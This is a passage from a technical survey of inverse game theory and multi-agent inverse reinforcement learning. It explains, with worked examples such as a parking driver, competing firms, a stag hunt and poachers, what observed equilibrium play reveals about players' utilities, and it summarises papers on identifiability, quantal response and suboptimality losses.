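Even without these two ambiguities, a single equilibrium usually leaves much of a player's utility undetermined. Suppose the player has $m$ actions, the opponent has $n$, and both use all of them. After removing the nonstrategic component, the observer has $(m-1)n$ utility differences to find. She gets $m-1$ equations from the equilibrium, because all the player's actions must have the same expected utility. That leaves $(m-1)(n-1)$ free numbers, one of which is the scale. The parking driver and his opponent had two actions each, which leaves 1 free number, the scale, so the observer could work out how the fine compared with the fee. With three actions each there are 4 free numbers, and with ten each there are 81.

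The observer learns still less about an action the player never takes. She can infer only that, against the opponent's usual behaviour, it would have done no better on average than the actions the player took. This gives her an inequality instead of an equation, so she can't tell how much worse the action would have done, if at all.

### Never and almost never

Since many utilities fit the same data, one response is to estimate the whole set of them. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues ask how many observations this takes. Two players repeatedly play one fixed equilibrium, and the observer sees only their actions. All utilities lie between $-1$ and $1$. (The paper uses losses, so its inequalities are reversed.) Every payoff table in the estimated set must differ by less than $\epsilon$ in every entry from some table in the true set,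 and vice versa. The estimate must meet this condition with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Their central example can be restated with the price game. When both firms always charge the low price, the feasible set contains every table of the firm's utilities with $u(\text{low},\text{low}) \ge u(\text{high},\text{low})$. If the firm instead charges the high price one week in a thousand, while its rival always charges the low one, an exact Nash equilibrium requires the two utilities to be equal, as it did for the driver who sometimes pays. A table with $u(\text{low},\text{low})=1$ and $u(\text{high},\text{low})=-1$ belongs to the first feasible set. The closest table in the second has 0 in both places, so the two sets are a distance of 1 apart. The distance would be the same if the firm charged the high price one week in a million.

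Yet the two firms leave almost the same record. Over two years of weekly prices, the firm that occasionally charges the high price will show no high price at all with probability $0.999^{104}$, or about 90 per cent. Barbara and colleagues prove that if the rare action has probability $\pi$, an observer who wants to be right in both cases needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/4\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\pi))}$$

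observations when the player never takes the action. With $\pi = 1/1000$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is about 1,600 weeks, or 31 years. As $\pi$ approaches zero the number grows without limit, so no fixed length of record is enough for every case.

To make the problem solvable, Barbara and colleagues assume a minimum action probability $\pi_{\min}$: any action that a player uses at all, the player uses at least that often. With $n$ actions per player, the number of observations needed in the worst case is then at least of the order of

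$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln(1/(1-\pi_{\min}))}+\frac{n+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The left term is the number of observations needed to find out which actions the players use. The right term is the number needed to measure how often they use them, and it quadruples when the observer halves the permitted error. A simple procedure matches this bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each action occurs, treats those frequencies as the equilibrium, and returns every payoff table that fits them.

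It works because, once the observer has the right list of actions, small errors in the frequencies cause only proportionately small errors in the utilities. No entry in a player's table needs to change by more than four times the total error in the opponent's frequencies. If the observer thinks the inspector patrols 30 per cent of the time but the true figure is 25, the total error is 0.1 (0.05 for patrolling and 0.05 for staying away), and the driver's utilities are off by at most 0.4.

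The weak point is that the observer cannot check $\pi_{\min}$ from the record. If an action is missing, the player may never take it, or may take it with a positive probability below $\pi_{\min}$.

The problem is less severe when the players are only approximately in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than some tolerance $\alpha$ by switching. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, and let $D$ be the utility of the low price minus that of the high price. If the firm never charges the high price, $D$ can be anything from $-0.2$ to 2. If it charges the high price one week in twenty, $D$ can be anything from about $-0.21$ to 2. The two ranges are nearly the same because even a firm with $D=2$ loses only $0.05\times 2=0.1$ on average by occasionally charging the high price, which is within the tolerance.

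A small tolerance gives little of this protection. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a firm that charges the high price five weeks in a thousand can have any $D$ up to 2. At six weeks in a thousand, the limit falls to about 1.67. The observer must therefore distinguish frequencies of 0.5 and 0.6 per cent, which takes a lot of data. Barbara and colleagues prove that the observer needs at least on the order of $(n+\ln(1/\delta))/(\epsilon^2\alpha)$ observations, and that the same counting procedure achieves this bound when $\epsilon$ is small. Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the requirement by ten. The observer must also know $\alpha$ in advance.

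These results concern how accurately she can estimate the feasible set. The set may still be very large, and more data will not shrink it.

### What graded mistakes reveal

A player who makes mistakes gives the observer more to work with, provided that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Under the usual form of quantal response, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is $\exp(\lambda \times \text{difference in expected utility})$, so the observer can solve for the difference:

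$$U(a)-U(b)=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

If a player chooses $a$ 80 per cent of the time and $b$ 20 per cent, the difference in utility between the two actions is $\ln 4/\lambda$, or about $1.39/\lambda$. For another player who splits 90/10, the difference is $\ln 9/\lambda$. If both players have the same $\lambda$, the second difference is about 1.6 times the first, whatever $\lambda$ is.

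In the original price game with $\lambda=0.5$, each firm charges the low price 83 per cent of the time. An observer who knows $\lambda$ can correctly infer that the low price is worth about \$3,170 a week more to the firm on average than the high price, since $\ln(0.83/0.17)/0.5\approx 3.17$. The firm gains \$4,000 in the 17 per cent of weeks when the rival's price is high and \$3,000 in the others. Gains of \$10,000 and about \$1,800 would produce the same average and the same behaviour.

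Quantal response therefore provides no more equations than a Nash equilibrium in which the player uses every action. Its first advantage is that players always use every action, so the observer always gets equations instead of inequalities. Its second is that these equations rule out the all-zero utility unless the player chooses completely at random.

An observer who does not know $\lambda$ still cannot recover the scale of the utilities. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, point out that a careful player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake, because doubling all the utilities and halving $\lambda$ leaves every probability unchanged. They remove this ambiguity by fixing the norm of the vector of utility weights in advance.

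In the simulations, the true length was 1 and the true value of $1/\lambda$ was 2. A method that assumed the correct value had an average error of 0.14. Assuming 1 instead raised the error to 0.50, and assuming 4 raised it to 1.04. Halving a list of length 1 produces an error of 0.5 and doubling it produces an error of 1, so nearly all of the error from a wrong assumption was in the scale. The relative weights, which show what matters more to the player, stayed close to correct.

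A zero-sum game provides more equations because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single payoff table describes both. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the two players' action frequencies to get $m+n-2$ linear equations. With ten actions each, that is 18 equations for 100 payoffs. They therefore assume that payoffs are a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and prove that the weights are unique exactly when $d$ of the equations are independent. In this example, the weights can be unique only if there are at most 18 features. No feature can have the same value in every outcome, because it would cancel out of every equation.

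*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition on the players' costs under which those costs lead to only one quantal response equilibrium. Zero-sum games meet the condition, but the game of two drivers choosing a side on a narrow road does not. The result does not imply that only one set of costs fits a given equilibrium, and Yu and colleagues state that different costs can produce the same one.

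In one of their examples, four rovers need to cross a square to the opposite side, and their direct paths all meet in the middle. Yu and colleagues look for costs that make every rover take the counterclockwise path instead. One solution is to make each rover's costs depend on which paths the others take. Another is to give the longer path a lower cost for each rover, whatever the others do. An observer could not tell from the rovers' movements whether they were avoiding one another or preferred the longer path. This ambiguity is harmless for Yu and colleagues because they are designing tolls and can use any costs that produce the desired behaviour. They choose costs with small entries. But the ambiguity is the central problem for anyone trying to infer the rovers' preferences from their behaviour.

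### Learning from a follower's mistakes

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, make the strongest case for mistakes as a source of information, and refer to "the blessing of bounded rationality". In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and responds. For instance, a platform sets its prices and then shoppers decide what to buy. Wu and colleagues give this example, with the leader's utility first:

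| | Follower: $j_1$ | Follower: $j_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: $i_1$** | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| **Leader: $i_2$** | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always picks $j_2$, so the leader does best with $i_2$ and never learns how much worse $j_1$ is for the follower. A follower who responds with $\lambda = 8$, which is within the range found in laboratory experiments, picks $j_1$ about 31 per cent of the time. The leader can recover the difference of 0.1 in the follower's utility from that frequency. This difference matters to her because, against this follower, $i_2$ yields about −30 on average and $i_1$ about 32.

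The leader can also vary her strategy, which an outside observer cannot do. Each strategy she tries gives $n-1$ equations about the follower's $m(n-1)$ utility differences, where $m$ is now the number of leader actions and $n$ the number of follower actions. Wu and colleagues prove that $m$ suitably different strategies are enough to recover all these differences if she can see the exact probabilities of the follower's actions. The simplest plan is to play each of her actions in turn and record the responses. She still cannot recover the nonstrategic component of the follower's utility, which depends only on her action.

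In practice the leader sees single responses instead of probabilities, and the number of responses she needs is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability of the follower's rarest response. Barbara and colleagues met the same obstacle. With $\lambda=16$, a follower takes an action that is worse by 0.5 about once for every 3,000 times he takes the better one. So the advantage of learning from a follower who is not fully rational shrinks as he becomes more rational. Wu and colleagues also found this in their simulations, although a version of their method that looked for more informative leader strategies was less affected. They tested only on artificial games, in some cases with ten million responses, and assumed that the leader knows $\lambda$.

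All these calculations depend on the exponential formula. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) proves that without further assumptions about the players' errors, quantal response can explain any behaviour in any one-shot game. For example, suppose $a$ is worth 0 to a player and $b$ is worth 0.1. The player judges $a$ correctly, but four times in five he undervalues $b$ by 1, and the rest of the time he overvalues it by 4. His errors average zero, yet he chooses $a$, the worse action, 80 per cent of the time.

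Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, respond by placing conditions directly on how players' choices depend on expected utilities. One condition is that players choose better actions more often. Under that condition alone, an 80/20 split shows which action is better but not by how much. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, develop a test that needs no particular formula for the errors and apply it to laboratory data. Roughly, it checks whether players' choices move in the right direction as payoffs change from game to game. An experimenter can run such a test because she sets the payoffs, which the observer in an inverse problem does not know.

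### Comparing the remedies

The parking driver can show what each remedy assumes. Let the fee be worth 1 to him and the fine $F$, and suppose he may also dislike cheating, by an amount $g$ on every day he does not pay. The inspector patrols a quarter of the time and the driver sometimes pays, so the two choices must cost him the same on average:

$$\tfrac14 F+g=1.$$

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. If neither can be negative, $F$ can be anything from 0 to 4.

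*Restricting the utilities* means deciding beforehand what the driver can care about. If the observer assumes $g=0$, she gets $F=4$. Kuleshov and Schrijvers's outcome matrices and the features that Liao and colleagues use are restrictions of this kind. Some restriction is unavoidable in a large game, but a wrong one may fit just as well. A driver with $F=2$ and $g=0.5$ produces the same record, so the observer couldn't tell from it that she had doubled the importance of the fine.

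*Choosing by a rule* keeps both unknowns and picks one solution. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is $F\approx0.24$ and $g\approx0.94$, which describes a driver who hardly minds the fine and pays almost entirely out of conscience. If the observer writes the same problem in terms of the *expected* fine, $F/4$, the same rule gives $F=2$ and $g=0.5$, even though only the units have changed. Liao and colleagues offer the smallest solution as an option when their equations do not determine the weights, and Cui and colleagues choose the most central one. Such rules make an answer stable, but they are evidence about the driver only if there is reason to expect his preferences to follow the rule.

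*Keeping the whole set* assumes the least, though it still requires the driver to be in equilibrium. The observer can then ask whether every solution gives the same answer to her question:

| Fine $F$ | Dislike of cheating $g$ | Patrols double | Patrols stop and the fee falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | pays | does not pay |
| 2 | 0.5 | pays | does not pay |
| 0.24 | 0.94 | pays | pays |

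She can predict that he will pay if patrols double, because that holds for every $F$ above zero, but she can't predict what he will do if they stop. Barbara and colleagues argue for this approach partly because it lets an observer postpone the choice. If she later learns that a game is symmetric, for example, she can add that fact as a constraint on the set she already has. In larger games, however, the solutions may agree on very little.

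*Observing several games* is the only one of the four that adds evidence about the driver. Suppose he also parks on a second street, where the fee is 1.5, the fine is the same and the inspector patrols half the time, and that he sometimes pays there too. Then $\tfrac12F+g=1.5$, and the two equations give $F=2$ and $g=0.5$. The second street has to differ from the first in a way that gives a new equation, which a street with the same fee and patrols would not do. The leader in Wu and colleagues' work can create the differences she needs, but an outside observer has to wait for them to occur.

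This is the best remedy when available, but it assumes the driver's preferences are the same in both places. If the second street runs past his office, where colleagues might see him, he may dislike cheating more there than on the first, which would leave the observer with two equations and three unknowns.

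## How are rewards inferred when a game unfolds over time?

In a game that lasts many steps, a player may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the situation it leads to. The observer sees only the choice and has to separate the two motives. Each player also responds to the others' policies, so the same preferences can produce different behaviour when those policies change.

### Profit later or satisfaction now

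In the earlier example, a price cut costs a firm 5 and closes its only rival. If the firm then earns 1 more in every later week, those gains are worth 9 at the time of the cut with a discount factor of 0.9, so the cut is worth 4 overall. Another firm has no interest in the extra profit but enjoys ruining rivals. Its reward is 4 in the week of the cut and 0 afterwards, so the cut is also worth 4 to this firm, and both firms cut their prices.

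Their rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which takes any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. Only $-\Phi$ of the starting state remains, which the agent cannot change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. In the example, $\Phi$ is 0 before the rival leaves and 10 afterward. Shaping then adds 9 in the week of the cut and subtracts 1 in every later week, which turns the first firm's reward into the second's.

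All the rewards that fit a single agent's policy have the form

$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-A(s,a).$$

Here $V(s)$ is again the value of state $s$, the sum is the expected value of the next state, and $A(s,a)$ is the *shortfall* $V(s)-Q(s,a)$, the amount the agent would lose by taking action $a$ once. For an agent that never makes mistakes, $A$ is zero for the actions it takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. The observer can choose $V$ freely. If she sets it to 4 while the rival is open and 10 afterwards, the reward for the cut is $4-9=-5$, as for the first firm. If she sets it to 4 and then 0, the reward is 4, as for the second firm.

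If the agent makes larger mistakes less often, its policy also reveals the shortfalls. Under quantal response, an action with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ has a shortfall of $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid s)}$. Researchers call such an agent *entropy-regularised* because its policy would be optimal if it received a bonus for spreading its choices ($V$ then includes the bonus). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the policy still does not restrict $V$. Each choice of $V$ gives exactly one reward function that fits the policy, and every reward function that fits comes from some $V$. A shopkeeper with 50 possible stock levels and five possible prices has 250 rewards, but her policy supplies only 200 independent numbers, which leaves one unknown for each stock level.

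Cao and colleagues also point out that a popular family of maximum-entropy methods in effect treats $V$ as constant and the agent as short-sighted. Such a method would count the first firm's later profit as part of the immediate reward for cutting its price.

### A second environment

The two firms come apart if the observer can see the same preferences at work under a different discount factor, or in a market where a new rival opens after one good week:

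| What the firm wants | Cut at $\gamma=0.9$ | Cut at $\gamma=0.5$ | Cut at $\gamma=0.9$, new rival after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later profit | 4 | −4 | −4.1 |
| The rival's ruin | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations usually determine the reward up to an added constant. The agents must share the same reward, the observer must know their discount factors, their environments and $\lambda$, and the environments must differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this last condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one shaping potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong one. This happens if prices have no effect on next week's trade, because the observer can then add any amount to all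 of a state's rewards without changing anybody's choices, whatever the discount factor. If the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91, the condition may hold, but small errors in the estimated policies will cause large errors in the reward.

Observing an agent who faces a deadline can replace observing the agent in a second environment. As the end of the season approaches, a shopkeeper has less future to consider, so she weighs immediate takings against later ones differently in November and in February. Cao and colleagues prove that her policy over the season determines the reward up to a constant if the reward does not depend on the date, the observer knows what leftover stock is worth, and the possible actions lead through sufficiently varied sequences of states.

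### When the environment contains other players

For a Markov game, the formula needs a reward, a value and a shortfall for each player $i$, and all the rewards and shortfalls depend on the joint action $\mathbf a$:

$$R_i(s,\mathbf a)=V_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)\,V_i(s')-A_i(s,\mathbf a).$$

Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version of this for a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The shortfall $A_i$ is zero when everybody plays the equilibrium action, and zero or more when player $i$ alone departs from it. When anyone else departs, $A_i$ can be any number, positive or negative, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone. (In their revision of February 2025, the printed formula has no shortfall in this last case, which would wrongly fix the reward there. Their own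 example leaves it free.)

If two coat shops each choose among five prices, there are 25 possible pairs of prices in each state. One pair is the equilibrium, four are departures by the first shop alone, and 20 involve a departure by its rival. The record therefore places no limit on the first shop's rewards for those 20 pairs, which make up four-fifths of the total.

From one player's point of view, the others' policies are part of the environment. Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise by averaging over the others' actions:

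$$P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

They average player $i$'s reward in the same way. This gives an ordinary one-agent problem that is valid only while the other players keep to their policies. If the rival shop hires a new manager, the first shop faces a new environment even though the street and the customers are the same.

Early algorithms avoided some of these complications. In 2010, Natarajan and colleagues assumed that a central controller coordinates all the players, so the players had no conflicts of interest. Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from 2019, trains a classifier for each player to tell recorded behaviour from simulated behaviour, while the simulated players learn to fool the classifiers. Tian, Qi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward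 for an action is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the action came from the record. The method requires the game to have only one equilibrium.

Fu and colleagues proposed solving a separate single-agent problem for each player while the others follow their recorded policies. This takes much less computation than finding equilibria, and the method guarantees that the recorded play is an approximate equilibrium of the learned rewards. But they warned that rewards learned this way can produce undesirable behaviour when the players meet new opponents.

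### A stag hunt with the wrong payoffs

Freihaut and Ramponi show how this can go wrong even in a one-shot game. Two hunters each choose to hunt either hare or stag, and catching a stag takes both of them. The observer sees both hunt stag. She learns only that neither would gain by being the only one to switch to hare, so both of the wrong games below fit what she saw. In the middle column, the stag hunter's payoff comes first.

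| | Both hunt stag | One hunts each | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First wrong game | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Second wrong game | 2, 2 | −1, 2 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, hunting hare together is also an equilibrium. It is not one in the first wrong game, because stag is always the better choice there. The second wrong game has new equilibria in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hare. Someone who computed an equilibrium from the second game's payoffs might recommend one of these, and in the true game both hunters would then get nothing.

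Freihaut and Ramponi measure such failures by the *Nash imitation gap*, the most any player could gain in the true game by changing only their own policy. The gap for the split is 3, because the hare hunter could join the other hunter and catch a stag. A gap of zero means the recommended play is an equilibrium of the true game. This difficulty does not arise in the same form with a single agent, because all optimal policies for a given reward function have the same expected return, whereas equilibria of the same game can give players very different returns.

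One remedy is to keep only rewards under which every equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. But the observer would have to know all those equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore consider players who make larger mistakes less often. Under the true payoffs, a hunter with $\lambda=0.5$ hunts stag 78 per cent of the time, and a partner with $\lambda=1$ does so 89 per cent of the time. If the observer knows both values of $\lambda$ and knows that the hunters' payoffs are symmetric, she can work out that stag is better by about 3 when the other hunts stag, and hare by about 1 when the other hunts hare, which rules out both wrong games.

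They also rely on the quantal response equilibrium being unique, which is not true in general. If $\lambda$ is 4 for both hunters, the true game has one equilibrium in which they almost always hunt stag and another in which each hunts stag about 3 per cent of the time. An observer who had recovered the payoffs perfectly would still not know which equilibrium a new pair of hunters would play.

Freihaut and Ramponi also bound the number of samples that are enough to keep the gap small when the observer can test every joint action in a simulator. The bound grows with the number of joint actions, and so exponentially with the number of players. (For very large groups, researchers often replace the individuals with a distribution and call the result a mean-field game.) The bound also grows with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by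 more than 10,000. For players who make graded mistakes, halving the probability of the rarest action also multiplies the bound by 16.

### Looking behind the average

A player's choices in a Markov game reveal at most each action's reward averaged over the other players' actions. Assuming a structure for the rewards can reveal more, as Liao and colleagues do with their zero-sum games and known features. Their method first estimates both players' policies from the record, then uses least squares to find the feature weights that best satisfy the resulting equations. If there are fewer independent equations than weights, it returns a *confidence set*, a region meant to contain all the weights that fit, with an allowance for sampling error. Suppose revenue and market share always rise and fall together, and the data show only that their weights sum to 3. The set is then a strip around the line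 of weights with that sum, and more data make the strip narrower but no shorter. The payoffs in each state also include the value of later states, so Liao and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities as well to recover the immediate rewards.

The alternative is to observe the player in several situations. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, study which changes of situation help identify the payoff. Suppose a firm's payoff may depend in any way on the state, its own action and its rivals' actions. If the rivals change their policies while the transition probabilities for each joint action stay the same, the observer sees new averages over the rivals' actions, but potential shaping still hides part of the payoff. If the transition probabilities change while the rivals' policies stay the same, shaping no longer hides any of the payoff but the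 averaging still does, so neither change can substitute for the other.

With $M$ states and $B$ possible joint actions by the rivals, she needs at least two sets of transition probabilities and

$$\left\lceil\frac{MB-1}{M-1}\right\rceil$$

different rival policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. When $B$ is no larger than $M$, this is just $B+1$. Liu and Lin check a case with two states, two actions for the firm and two for its rival, which gives eight unknown payoffs. Three rival policies under one set of transition probabilities supply six independent equations. A second set of transition probabilities brings this to seven, leaving only a constant undetermined.

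Restricting the payoffs reduces the number of rival policies needed. In a market with ten states and five rivals, each of which either enters or stays out, the rivals' choices have 32 possible combinations, so an unrestricted payoff requires 36 rival policies. If the payoff depends only on the number of entrants and changes in proportion to it, three policies are enough.

Even with enough equations, the answer can be useless if a rival's policies barely differ across markets. For example, a rival that enters three markets with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 has three distinct but nearly identical policies. Liu and Lin prove that if the differences between policies are ten times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of one rival. If the payoff depends on two rivals jointly, as when the market is unprofitable only if both enter, the observer needs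 10,000 times as much. Extra variation in the transition probabilities does not help.

Their data on US airlines illustrate the problem. They ask what American's decisions to serve a route can reveal about how Southwest's presence affects American's payoffs. Southwest is active in 95.4 per cent of 2,204 route-quarters, leaving little variation to learn from. In their main specification, the equations determine 42 of 48 payoff directions. Even the best-measured effect that depends on Southwest has a confidence interval 52.7 units wide on a log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour spans only 8.9. Shrinking the interval to that width would take about 35 times as much information. An analyst who only counted equations would call this effect identified, although the data barely constrain it.

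### Regrouping the players

Players may also care about one another. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model a player in a group $g$ of $n$ players as maximising

$$R_{g,i}(s,\mathbf a)=r_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\kappa_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\in g,\;k\ne i}r_k(s,a_k),$$

where $r_i$ is the player's own reward and $\kappa_i$ is the player's altruism. A selfish player has $\kappa_i=0$, and a negative value means that the player likes to see others do badly. With two players, the game is zero-sum if both values are −1 and fully cooperative if both are 1.

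The other players' rewards do not depend directly on player $i$'s action. In a one-shot game, $i$'s altruism would therefore have no effect on behaviour and could not be inferred from it. In a game that unfolds over time, altruism does affect behaviour, because actions change the shared state. For example, a cook who leaves ingredients within a colleague's reach, or stands in front of the cooking pot, affects what the colleague can earn next.

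A single group is still not enough to separate the two motives, since a cook who passes ingredients may enjoy passing them or may want his colleague to succeed. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each player in two groups can separate them. A change in $\kappa_i$ would have to be offset by a change in $r_i$, but the offset needed differs between colleagues. If the colleagues behave differently enough, the observations determine the altruism levels exactly and the players' own rewards up to a constant. With one extra player, three groups can be enough. For a two-player game, these are the three possible pairs of three people.

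This is compatible with Liu and Lin's result because Villin and Dimitrakakis restrict the rewards. When a player's reward does not depend directly on the other players' actions, changing another player's policy has the same effect as changing the transition probabilities.

They tested the idea on simulated players. Their main method first estimates which policies could have produced the record, then favours rewards under which those policies are close to a quantal response. In random games with three players and 512 states, four players took turns in different groups. In a simulated kitchen with 3,420 states, two of three slightly hostile chefs worked each shift. The total amount of data was the same whether it came from one group or several. The errors below are scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

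| Quantity inferred | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism, random games | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Altruism, kitchen | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Chefs' own rewards, kitchen | 0.016 | 0.225 |

They then replaced one chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and a chosen level of altruism. When the rewards were inferred from several groups, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards, even at levels of altruism that no chef had shown. When the rewards came from an earlier method applied to one group, raising the partner's intended altruism did not help the remaining chef and sometimes made things worse, because the partner promoted things the chef did not want.

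Regrouping helps less clearly with their other method, which assumes outright that the players follow a quantal response equilibrium. Its altruism error in the three-player random games was 0.040 with several groups and 0.059 with one. Since a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous in theory, the method's prior assumptions probably explain some of its accuracy with one group. The simulated players also fitted the model because they knew one another's rewards and were equally altruistic towards everyone. A real chef may be generous to one colleague and resent another. His altruism would then change with the group, and comparing groups would no longer separate it from his own rewards.

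### Learning enough to act well

An observer may not need the exact rewards to decide how to act. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds with graded mistakes. They ask whether the leader's best policy under the inferred reward is close to the best under the true one. Two different rewards are equally good for this purpose if they lead to the same policy.

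Suppose a ranger has always patrolled the river half the time. One poacher values hunting there at 2, less 2 if there is a patrol. Another values it at 1 and doesn't mind patrols. Both expect 1 from the river. If the forest is worth 0 and $\lambda=1$, both choose the river 73 per cent of the time. If the ranger moves to the river permanently, the first will go there half the time and the second still 73 per cent of the time. She cannot tell from the old record which poacher she faces, however long the record is. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games this ambiguity keeps the leader's loss above a fixed amount, even with unlimited data from one fixed policy.

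Wu and colleagues had already let the leader vary her strategy to recover the follower's utilities. Bergerault and colleagues choose each new policy for the information it is expected to provide, given everything the leader has seen so far. They prove that, after a warm-up phase, her expected loss from remaining errors is at most of the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$, where $d$ is the number of reward features and $K$ the number of further responses. Halving this bound takes four times as many responses. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

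The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with $\lambda$ times the size of the reward weights. Raising that product from 2 to 4 makes the warm-up about 110 times longer. The algorithm can run with a shorter warm-up or none, but the guarantee then no longer applies. In a simulated anti-poaching task where the poachers followed the response formula it assumes, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including methods that learned from play already at equilibrium.

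The guarantee covers repeated one-shot games, in which today's patrol does not change tomorrow's situation. In a dynamic game, the ranger would also have to steer the reserve into states where the poacher's choices are informative, and his choices would depend on what he expected her to do later. Bergerault and colleagues leave that case open.

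## What if the observer's model of the players is wrong?

To work out what the players want, the observer has to assume something about how their preferences lead to actions. Usually she assumes that they are in equilibrium, that they know one another's preferences, and that their mistakes, if any, follow a known formula. When the players don't fit one of these assumptions, she tends to attribute the resulting behavior to their preferences.

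### Noisy play

Suppose a firm can produce anything from 0 to 10 units a week and earns most when it produces 5. Its weekly profit is $b(5x-x^2/2)$, where $x$ is its output and $b$ determines how sharply profit falls as output moves away from 5. One week a machine runs slightly fast and the firm produces 5.1. The observer needs to measure how badly this record fits the parameters she is considering.

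The usual loss function for Cui and colleagues' condition on slopes, which mathematicians call a *variational inequality*, can overstate how much a firm could have gained by changing its output. At an output of 5.1, the slope of profit is $-0.1b$. The loss function extends that slope in a straight line down to zero output, the furthest the firm could go, and so computes a missed gain of $0.1b\times5.1=0.51b$. By going back to 5, the firm would have gained only $b\times0.1^2/2=0.005b$, about a hundredth of that figure.

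Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, use the real gain. For $N$ observed plays $\hat x^1,\dots,\hat x^N$ and parameters $\theta$, their *suboptimality loss* is

$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_i\max_{x_i}\big[\,U_i(x_i,\hat x^j_{-i};\theta)-U_i(\hat x^j;\theta)\,\big].$$

This is the total gain from deviating alone that Goktas and colleagues' stabiliser minimises, averaged over the observations.

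The loss is convex if utilities are linear in $\theta$, because the gain from any one deviation is then also linear in $\theta$. The maximum of linear functions is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. An algorithm that always moves downhill will therefore reach the lowest point. Each step requires computing only each player's best response to the others' recorded actions, not an equilibrium.

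Feik and colleagues also prove what a small loss guarantees. If $x^*$ is the equilibrium that the parameters predict, then for each observation, under conditions that make this equilibrium unique,

$$\Big(\mu-\frac L2\Big)\,\lVert\hat x-x^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\ell_{\text{sub}}\;\le\;\ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the players' incentives push play back towards the equilibrium, $L$ measures how sharply each player's utility curves, and $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ is the loss based on slopes. For the single firm, $\mu$ and $L$ both equal $b$, so the left side is $0.005b$, which equals the suboptimality loss. Whenever $\mu$ is more than half of $L$, a small loss means the predicted play is close to the observed play.

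Feik and colleagues compared the two losses on simulated Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. Twenty firms sold in seven markets, and each firm had access to only some of them. For each of 50 sets of true parameters, they computed equilibria under 20 different demand conditions, added random noise, and used each method's parameter estimates to predict output under new conditions. With almost no noise, both methods predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5 per cent of the firms' output, the variational-inequality method's error rose sharply, while the other method's error grew slowly. Additional noisy observations made the variational-inequality method worse and the other method better.

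The variational-inequality method failed because its estimates became degenerate. It can reduce its loss on inconsistent data by choosing parameters under which profit hardly depends on output. The slope of profit is then small at every recorded output, so the firms have little reason to choose one output over another, and the parameters predict almost nothing about their choices.

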